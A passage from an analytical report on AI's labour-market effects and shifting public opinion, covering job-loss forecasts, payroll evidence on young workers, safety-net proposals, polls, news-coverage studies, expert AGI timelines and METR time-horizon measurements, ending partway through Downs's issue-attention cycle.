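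Etzioni accepted a tax on robots that replace workers, but compared a token tax to "taxing keystrokes on a typewriter". Tokens measure how much people use AI, not how many jobs it replaces. A hospital that used millions of tokens to help doctors read scans, without dismissing anyone, would pay more tax than a small firm that replaced its only clerk with a chatbot that used very few. Gates had anticipated part of this problem and wanted to protect clearly beneficial uses, but someone would have to decide which uses qualified. Etzioni also warned that taxing American tokens could push customers towards Chinese models.

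A robot tax has limits too. Gates imagined a worker who earns $20 an hour losing a job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. A tax of $3 an hour would leave the robot $7 cheaper than the worker, so most employers would probably still buy it. At that level the tax would do more to pay for retraining than to save the job.

Etzioni also opposed new agencies, because existing ones could act sooner. The events of June partly support both him and Gates. The Commerce Department could act immediately using a power it already had, whereas Gates admitted that his new institutions would take years to build. But the department's order cut allies off from a tool they were using for defence, a week after the president had said that no company should be able to do that to the United States. A small office with authority over several departments might have noticed the conflict, and Congress could create one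 without waiting for an international organisation.

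## Forecasts of job loss from AI, 2013 to 2026

The fear of job loss behind Gates's robot tax had risen and faded once since 2013. That year two Oxford researchers estimated that computers might soon be able to do 47 per cent of American jobs. In 2016 economists writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the share at 9 per cent. By 2022 employers were complaining that they couldn't find enough workers. Alarm returned in 2025. By late 2026 there was evidence that American companies were hiring fewer young people for office work, but nobody could say how much of the decline AI had caused.

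### Why the estimates were so far apart

For the higher estimate, Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, worked with machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations by whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of their tasks, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on these labels and nine measures of what each occupation demands, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations.

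Frey and Osborne found that 47 per cent of American workers, about 65 million people, were in occupations with a probability of being automated above 70 per cent. They thought computers might be able to do these jobs within "perhaps a decade or two". They did not forecast how many jobs employers would cut or how many new ones would appear. But they wrote that computers were likely to replace workers in the highest-scoring occupations "relatively soon", which encouraged people to read the 47 per cent figure as a forecast.

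Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title often do different work. They used an international survey in which workers described their own tasks, calculated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's scores, and gave each worker a new score. Only 9 per cent of American workers scored 70 per cent or more. Across 21 countries, the share averaged 9 per cent and ranged from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria.

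Frey and Osborne, for example, gave bookkeeping clerks a score of 98 per cent, so all of them counted as at high risk. But computers handled group work and face-to-face contact badly, and Arntz and colleagues found that only 24 per cent of these clerks did their jobs without either. The table applies both methods to 100 clerks, using invented individual scores of 80 and 55 per cent.

| | Scored as one occupation | Scored by each clerk's tasks |
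|---|---|---|
| 24 clerks who work alone | 98% | 80% |
| 76 clerks who work with other people | 98% | 55% |
| Average score | 98% | 61% |
| Clerks at high risk (70% or more) | 100 | 24 |

The average score falls by a little over a third, but the number of clerks at high risk falls by three-quarters, because most of them now score just below the cut-off. A cut-off can have the same effect with real data. A press article republished by the Center for Jobs describes a later OECD paper in which 14 per cent of jobs across 32 countries had at least a 70 per cent chance of automation. A further 32 per cent had a chance between 50 and 70 per cent. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, the total would have been 46 per cent, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's figure for the United States.

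Clerks below the cut-off could still lose their jobs. If software took over half the work of the 76 clerks who deal with other people, an employer might keep 38 and dismiss the rest. Arntz and colleagues gave reasons to expect fewer losses than the scores suggested: companies adopt technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and cheaper production can create jobs elsewhere.

Arntz and colleagues built their estimate of 9 per cent from Frey and Osborne's scores, so any mistake in the original 70 labels could affect both estimates. Frey and Osborne had thought computers unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the next few decades. In a 2023 reappraisal, after the release of ChatGPT, they acknowledged that generative AI had widened the range of tasks computers could do.

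### From calm to a warning with a deadline

The World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016) presented the more reassuring, lower estimate to the public with the answer "Well, probably not". Employment figures then seemed to settle the argument. In January 2023 American unemployment was 3.4 per cent, the lowest since 1969, and employers had added almost 20 million jobs in ten years. Employment had grown even in transport and warehousing, where Frey and Osborne had expected computers to replace most workers in a first wave.

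This didn't refute their estimate, since "a decade or two" from 2013 runs to 2033. The 1966 automation commission had found that strong demand could keep unemployment low while machines eliminated particular jobs. But few people worry about work running out when employers are struggling to hire.

In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent. His warning was easier to test than Frey and Osborne's because it was about actual job losses and had a deadline.

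By September 2026 commentators could find support for almost any view. On 4 September The Economist ran the headline "The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here" (Burning Glass Institute, *In the news*). The magazine estimated that AI had created about a million American jobs since mid-2023 and caused about 200,000 layoffs, according to SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026). Less than three weeks later, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported on three scenarios from Anthropic for the American job market over the next four years.

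### What has happened to young workers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from the records of ADP, which processes payrolls for millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used these records to track employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service. It found that their employment had fallen 13 per cent relative to that of workers less exposed to AI. The paper's November 2025 revision put the decline at 16 per cent.

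In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a gap of 19 per cent, using data up to June. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

The earlier two figures adjust for changes in each company's overall hiring and the last does not, so the three are not directly comparable, even though they appear to rise steadily. On the newer measure, the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, according to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

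A gap of 19 per cent compares employment in the more exposed group with employment in the less exposed group. It is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Suppose each group started with 1,000 workers, and the less exposed group grew to 1,100. A 19 per cent gap would leave 891 in the more exposed group, 109 fewer than at the start. Companies could produce that result without dismissing anyone, by hiring too few people to replace those who left or turned 26.

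The paper also lists several cautions. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, part of it began before generative AI was common, and it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. The latest results also depend more on the choice of statistical model once the researchers adjust for companies' overall hiring.

Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had feared that the class of 2026 might face the highest graduate unemployment in years. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) checked this with a government household survey, comparing recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, before and during the summer of 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

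Both results can be right. A graduate who wanted to write software but took a job in a café counts as employed in the household survey, while ADP's records would show one fewer young programmer. Fairlie and Wu also looked at graduates in general, so a problem in a few occupations could fail to show up in the average.

AI may have affected pay as well. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in the most exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. But the effect was largest among low-paid service workers, whose wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, and the end of that boom could explain much of the slowdown. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that the changes were mainly in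 employment rather than pay.

In the summer of 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3 per cent said yes, and about 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The survey is useful evidence against claims of mass layoffs, but it cannot count jobs that companies never advertised because of AI.

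### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, tried to count those missing jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimates that white-collar employment would have reached about 33.4 million if it had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The actual number was 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer.

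White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That fall made up less than half of the gap between actual and expected white-collar employment, and the rest was expected growth that did not happen. The researchers found that the gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how fast white-collar employment was expected to grow. If it would have grown 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly than expected after 2019 even without AI, the gap would shrink to about 1 million.

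The researchers named two other possible causes, high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The dates support both. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to above 5 per cent by mid-2023, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Meta almost doubled its workforce between the end of 2019 and September 2022, then announced 11,000 job cuts three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. White-collar employment began to fall only five months after that release, too soon for most companies to have reorganised their work around AI.

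Frey and Osborne noted in 2013 that the ideal experiment would need two identical economies, only one of which had the new technology. A more realistic method is to compare different jobs within the same company, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did in 2025. If high interest rates make a company cut all its hiring by a tenth, this comparison removes the effect. But if the company cuts hiring of junior programmers more than hiring of warehouse staff, the difference can look like an effect of AI.

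Data on job advertisements have a similar problem. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average for 2021–26, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed. That points to a cause particular to those industries, but some of them hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, which raises the average used for comparison.

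AI probably explains part of the gap, and perhaps a growing part. The hiring boom alone can't easily explain why the shortfall among young workers in ADP's data was still widening in mid-2026, more than three years after the boom ended. But the evidence doesn't support attributing all 1.5 million missing jobs, or any precise fraction of them, to AI.

### Employers and students respond

Some companies acted on the boldest claims about AI and then changed course. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again. But it kept the assistant, and its total workforce continued to shrink.

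Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a clearer reversal. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime. The bank apologised in August, admitted that it still needed the jobs and let the workers stay.

These cases show that managers can cut staff before checking whether AI can do the work. The cases are weaker evidence about the AI agents of late 2026, which could do much more. Most companies could also, less visibly, hire fewer beginners or ask more of them. Dan Priest, the chief AI officer of the consulting firm PwC in the United States, told Fortune (2026) that employers were changing what they wanted from entry-level staff, but couldn't "simply raise the bar and hope talent appears".

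Enrolment in American computing programmes fell in 2026. Fear of AI is a plausible reason, but visa restrictions may also have contributed, because many graduate students in computing come from abroad.

Some people with established careers also left before AI could replace them. SmarterArticles retells The Guardian's account of a software engineer who joined the police because corporate work no longer felt secure. A few such stories don't show how common this is. The students' decisions are risky either way, because someone who starts a degree in 2026 will look for work around 2030, the deadline for Amodei's prediction.

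### What displaced workers could rely on

Unemployment insurance is the main American protection for people who lose a job. States run it, and benefits currently last up to 26 weeks, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. But applicants normally need recent earnings to qualify, so a graduate whom nobody has hired gets nothing. This makes the system a poor answer to a problem that consists mainly of employers hiring fewer people.

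The government also had older retraining programmes and one for workers hurt by foreign trade. The table compares them with the support specifically for AI.

| Support | Position by December 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Available in every state | Usually excludes people with no recent earnings |
| Federal retraining grants | Roughly $3 billion a year in recent budgets | Small for a large change in employment |
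| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Closed to new groups of workers since July 2022 | Never covered job losses caused only by automation |
| RAISE US | More than $500 million in private money | Starting in only four states |

Retraining has a mixed record, as it did in the 1960s. In a large randomised trial of federal job services, which the research company Mathematica reported in 2017, access to training money had not raised people's earnings after 30 months, but personal help from career advisers had. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change occupation over the next decade, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Ramírez and colleagues work for McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on such changes, but even their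 low estimate is far more people than existing programmes could handle.

Trade Adjustment Assistance was the closest the United States had to a full programme for displaced workers. Congress created it in 1962 for people who lost jobs to imports. It paid for long courses, income support during training and some moving costs, and could top up the wages of older workers who took lower-paid jobs. The economist Benjamin Hyman found that workers who entered the programme earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers whose applications failed, though the annual benefit faded. Congress let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in July 2022. Unemployment was then below 4 per cent, which may have made the programme seem less urgent, but it had also become part of a dispute over trade policy.

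By early December 2026 Congress had created no comparable programme for workers displaced by AI. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Labor Department to use existing money for rapid retraining where it could. According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), RAISE US began work in June 2026 in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, with Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic among its partners. Its $500 million would be about $45 for each of the 11 million workers in McKinsey's estimate, so it could test ideas but not replace a national programme.

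CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes several proposals from members of Congress. In September Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill to make the companies that gain most from AI pay into a federal fund for workers (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). In October Senator Ron Wyden proposed national minimum standards for unemployment insurance and wider eligibility, with benefits for up to 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. The 7.1 per cent rate of May 1961, when Kennedy asked Congress to pay for retraining, would have been too low for the full 52 weeks.

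Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed in 2025 that large employers report layoffs caused by AI. This would give the government better information, but companies might not know or admit the cause, and a count of layoffs would miss jobs that were never filled. ADP's records can reveal some of that missing hiring. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'It's not going away'* that Brynjolfsson and ADP's Nela Richardson were working on a live dashboard to track it.

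Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wanted the government to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, much as the 1966 commission proposed public jobs. These jobs could help graduates who don't qualify for unemployment insurance, though someone who trained to write software might not want to work in a care home.

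## What polls, news archives and forecasts show about the swings

Polls and news archives mostly do not show opinion turning more than once since 2022, which suggests that the swings among commentators did not reach the wider public. American opinion of AI hardened in 2023 and then barely moved overall. News coverage grew, and the measured ability of AI systems kept rising. Only the forecasts of some AI experts clearly reversed.

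### American opinion since 2021

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks people each year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the full series. The last two columns show the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

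| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Concerned, ages 18–29 | Concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| Summer 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

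Almost all of the overall change came in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, when concern rose by 14 points. Concerned people already outnumbered excited ones by two to one in 2021, so this rise did not reverse public opinion. By June 2026 the ratio was nearly six to one.

The small movements since 2023 could be chance. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for its latest survey of 3,488 adults, and the margin for a difference between two such surveys is about 2.5 points. An annual poll can also miss a short swing. Pew's 2025 survey took place two months before GPT-5 disappointed its users, and the next one came after alarm had returned, so neither would have recorded any brief drop in worry that autumn.

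Two large changes also cancelled out within the steady total. Between 2023 and 2026 concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), but by June 2025 the two parties were level, at 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats. A year later Democrats were the more concerned party, at 56 per cent compared with 49 per cent of Republicans.

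Worry about jobs grew more steadily. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61 to 73 per cent.

People did not become more positive about AI as chatbot use grew. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of adults in another Pew survey used chatbots, up from 33 per cent two years earlier. In the same survey, 16 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40 per cent expected a negative one.

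### How much depends on the question

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared Pew's results with four other American polls from 2026. All five used probability samples, in which the pollster selects people at random, for example by writing to random addresses. Opt-in polls, by contrast, use panels that anyone can join, and some members click through the questions carelessly. In one opt-in poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a probability sample, 3 per cent agreed.

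More people were negative than positive in all five polls, but the size of the gap depended on the answers offered. Pew and Gallup offered a middle option, and only 9 per cent chose the positive one. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 34 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm and 55 per cent expected more harm. That 55 per cent is close to Pew's negative share of 52 per cent, so many people who choose a middle answer may lean towards optimism when there isn't one. This is only a guess, because the questions were not identical.

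Gallup's polls also show concern easing somewhat after 2023. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent that year to 31 per cent in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. That was still more than twice the share who thought it did more good.

Poll questions about extreme risks need particular care. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38 per cent said very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73 per cent believe the risk exists, but someone can be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely.

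YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that, in a survey that month, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. Pew found a gap in the same direction. YouGov uses an opt-in panel and weights it to resemble the population, which reduces self-selection bias but may not remove it. The report's title also suggests that opinion was moving faster after the summer's incidents than Pew's annual figures could show.

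General questions about AI also hide differences between its uses. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, reports that people tend to support AI that helps experts, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust AI that replaces human judgement or threatens their rights.

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). The median share of people who were more concerned than excited was 34 per cent across all 25 countries, and in South Korea it was only 16 per cent.

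### More news, but not always worse news

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), the longest study of AI coverage, shows that attention can swing while tone stays much the same. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to rate each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic.

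AI's share of the newspaper's coverage fell after enthusiasm for the technology collapsed in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from 2009. Yet optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Some specific worries grew. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI more than tripled since the 1980s, although the raters found only 231 such mentions in thirty years.

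*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) studied 5,846 articles from popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, coverage of AI rose tenfold, and articles gave more space to experts and political leaders and linked AI more closely to danger.

Coverage then peaked in January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024, according to a study of 293,729 articles from January 2022 to July 2025 by the European Commission's research service (JRC, 2025). The May peak coincided with the extinction statement. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* also found an early surge followed by steadier attention, in 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages. But it found a generally hopeful tone, particularly in South and East Asia, so the darker turn in English-language news was not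 worldwide.

The share of Wall Street Journal articles that mention AI alongside risk rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with the sharpest rise after 2022. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted articles that contained both an AI term and a word such as "risk", "fear" or "crisis".

This count measures attention better than alarm. An article about overpriced AI shares would qualify, so both talk of a bubble and fear of dangerous AI could raise the figure. Shen sorted the articles into 18 topics and read 20 from each. In four of the topics, at most three of the 20 articles discussed a harm from AI in any detail.

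American newspapers may also sound alarmed about AI because they sound alarmed about most topics. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared articles published in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. They used two AI models to identify each article's tone and implied lesson, such as a call for caution.

| Share of articles with a negative tone | About AI | About other subjects |
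|---|---|---|
| North America | 33% | 41% |
| The other three regions | 13–15% | 15–25% |

North American articles about AI were more negative than AI articles from elsewhere, but less negative than North American articles about other subjects. They were also 15 percentage points more likely than AI articles from elsewhere to contain a lesson about caution. That gap shrank to 5 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, so the more negative tone accounts for about two-thirds of it.

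American outlets also emphasize different AI risks depending on their politics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning ones wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm. Two readers could therefore become equally worried about AI but want quite different laws.

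None of these studies extends into 2026, and only Shen's covers the autumn of 2025. They support the account that coverage turned towards danger in 2023, at least in English-language news, but they cannot show whether the tone changed again with the talk of a bubble and the return of alarm.

### Experts who changed their forecasts twice

Forecasts by AI researchers moved in one direction, toward earlier dates. In 2022 researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, that date was 2047. The wording of the question affected answers even more than in the opinion polls. Asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the researchers gave even odds for 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

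Published forecasts by individuals often show a clearer reversal. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said there was a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental work, by 2027. By April 2025, when he and his colleagues published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*, he had moved his date to 2028. That November he said "around 2030".

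Then he moved his forecasts earlier again. In August 2026 he gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human researchers to do so, would exist before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, all forecast that such a system would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down.

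The new evidence came from a single company. The evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that actual progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They published quickly and warned that their model might contain errors. The case for 2027 would be much weaker at the low end of METR's range.

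The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind three days later. In June 2025 he had argued that AI could not learn on the job as people do, and gave even odds that it would by 2032. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason.

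These reversals were smaller than the change in public debate. At his most cautious, Kokotajlo moved his date back by about three years, and he never suggested, as Newport did in August 2025, that progress had stalled. He and Patel also tied their new dates to specific evidence, so readers can check whether the changes were justified.

### What measured capability did meanwhile

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has each model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50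 per cent. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and the model is usually several times faster.

The first four estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the earlier figures using 228 tasks. The last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
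| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5 persuaded many commentators that progress had stalled, but it was almost exactly on trend. On METR's revised figures, time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3, so its horizon should have been about 1.8 times as long as o3's, which it was. This test is weaker than it looks, because the ranges of the two estimates overlap and METR included GPT-5 when calculating the trend. But METR's original estimates, available that August, also showed a clear increase, from 94 minutes for o3 to more than two hours for GPT-5.

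*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In January Cotra, who later joined METR, had predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, and in March called that forecast much too conservative. The November figure is close to the January forecast, but an exact comparison is impossible because the tasks changed.

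### How far to trust the time horizon

The speed of improvement is more certain than any single model's time horizon. METR's revision in January 2026 cut one estimate of GPT-4's time horizon by 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

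Such errors are most likely for long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. Only 5 of them had times from people who had done them, and METR estimated the rest. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Multiplying a time horizon by the same amount may not mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Early growth on METR's chart may overstate how much models improved, while the later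 growth is harder to dismiss. The paper does not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

The largest uncertainty is how well METR's results apply to ordinary work. Its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and it likens its human completion times to those of a new employee or contractor who does not know the project. In the November update, models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

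*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam tested extrapolations of METR's results rather than the results themselves, and real projects are messier than test tasks. Still, the gap is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 27-hour horizon can replace an employee for three working days.

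### The four series side by side

The table compares the four series with the prevailing mood among commentators. The forecasts are dates by which people thought advanced AI had about a 50% chance of arriving, and they defined advanced AI differently.

| Year and mood | Pew: more concerned / more excited | News coverage | Forecasts | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022, excitement | 38% / 15% | About to rise tenfold | 2060 (researchers) | Under a minute |
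| 2023, alarm | 52% / 10% | Peaks in January and May; more about danger | 2047 (researchers) | 4 minutes |
| 2024, alarm fading | 51% / 11% | Peak early in the year | 2027 (Kokotajlo) | About 5 minutes (GPT-4o) |
| 2025, talk of a bubble | 50% / 10% | 7.7% of Wall Street Journal articles mention AI and risk | 2028, then about 2030 (Kokotajlo) | 5.3 hours by November |
| 2026, alarm | 52% / 9% | Not yet studied | 2027 (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Up to 27 hours by November |
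| Direction | One jump, then level | Upward in waves | Reversed twice | Upward throughout |

The forecasts from 2024 onward come from one unusually bold forecaster, Kokotajlo, so the jump from 2047 to 2027 reflects a change of source as well as opinion. His dates can be compared with one another, and they moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, matching the shifts in public debate.

Americans' concern about AI held steady as governments changed their tone. In the first half of 2025, when governments were dropping the word "safety" from the names of their institutes, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, about the same share as in 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit. Politicians would have been wrong to take the new tone in Washington and Paris as a sign that voters had stopped worrying.

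## Why the debate swings

American opinion about AI changed once after 2022 and then held steady, while commentators changed direction several times. A good explanation of the swings has to account for both. Writers on technology and politics have suggested five explanations: evidence arrives in bursts, attention rises and fades on its own, promises raise money and then disappoint, interested parties push opinion both ways, and the swings come more from changes in who is speaking than from people changing their minds. All five could be partly true, but each implies a testable prediction, and several of those predictions failed.

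### Evidence arrives in lumps

AI has improved fairly steadily, but most people notice only when a company releases a product or something goes wrong. According to METR, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled about every 131 days from 2023. Someone who used the newest model every week would have seen that length grow by less than 4 per cent a week. Someone who tried a chatbot once and came back two years later would have found the newest model handling tasks nearly fifty times as long. The first person might think progress had stalled, while the second might think it had sped up sharply.

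Incidents also occur at irregular intervals, as Birkland's work on focusing events suggests. *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events* (2026) found that coverage surges when a disaster begins and then declines gradually. An accident can therefore dominate the news for a few weeks even if the danger existed long before it.

If this explanation is right, the mood should turn within weeks of a release or an incident, in the direction the new evidence points. The timing mostly fits. The pause letter of March 2023 came eight days after GPT-4, talk of a bubble spread in the weeks after GPT-5, and the alarm of 2026 grew after Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in. The main exception is early 2025, when Washington changed its tone because of an election. Another is the Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964, which did not follow any particular event.

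The direction of the swings is less well justified. GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend, yet many commentators took it as a sign that progress had stopped. ChatGPT was also a smaller technical advance than the reaction suggested, since OpenAI built it on a model it had finished training early in 2022. The main change in November 2022 was that anyone could try such a model for free.

Newspapers in different regions also drew different lessons from much the same events. Piper and Pearman found that North American articles about AI used language about risk, greed and exploitation unusually often, while those from China, India and the Middle East put more weight on development, prosperity and cooperation. A new model can start a debate almost everywhere at once, but local reporting habits affect whether the debate leans toward optimism or alarm.

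### Attention rises and fades

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that Americans rarely concentrate on any domestic problem for long, even one that matters a great deal. His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** The harm exists, and is often at its worst, but only some experts and campaigners are alarmed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events make the public notice, and people feel confident that the country can solve the problem quickly.
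3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the harm.
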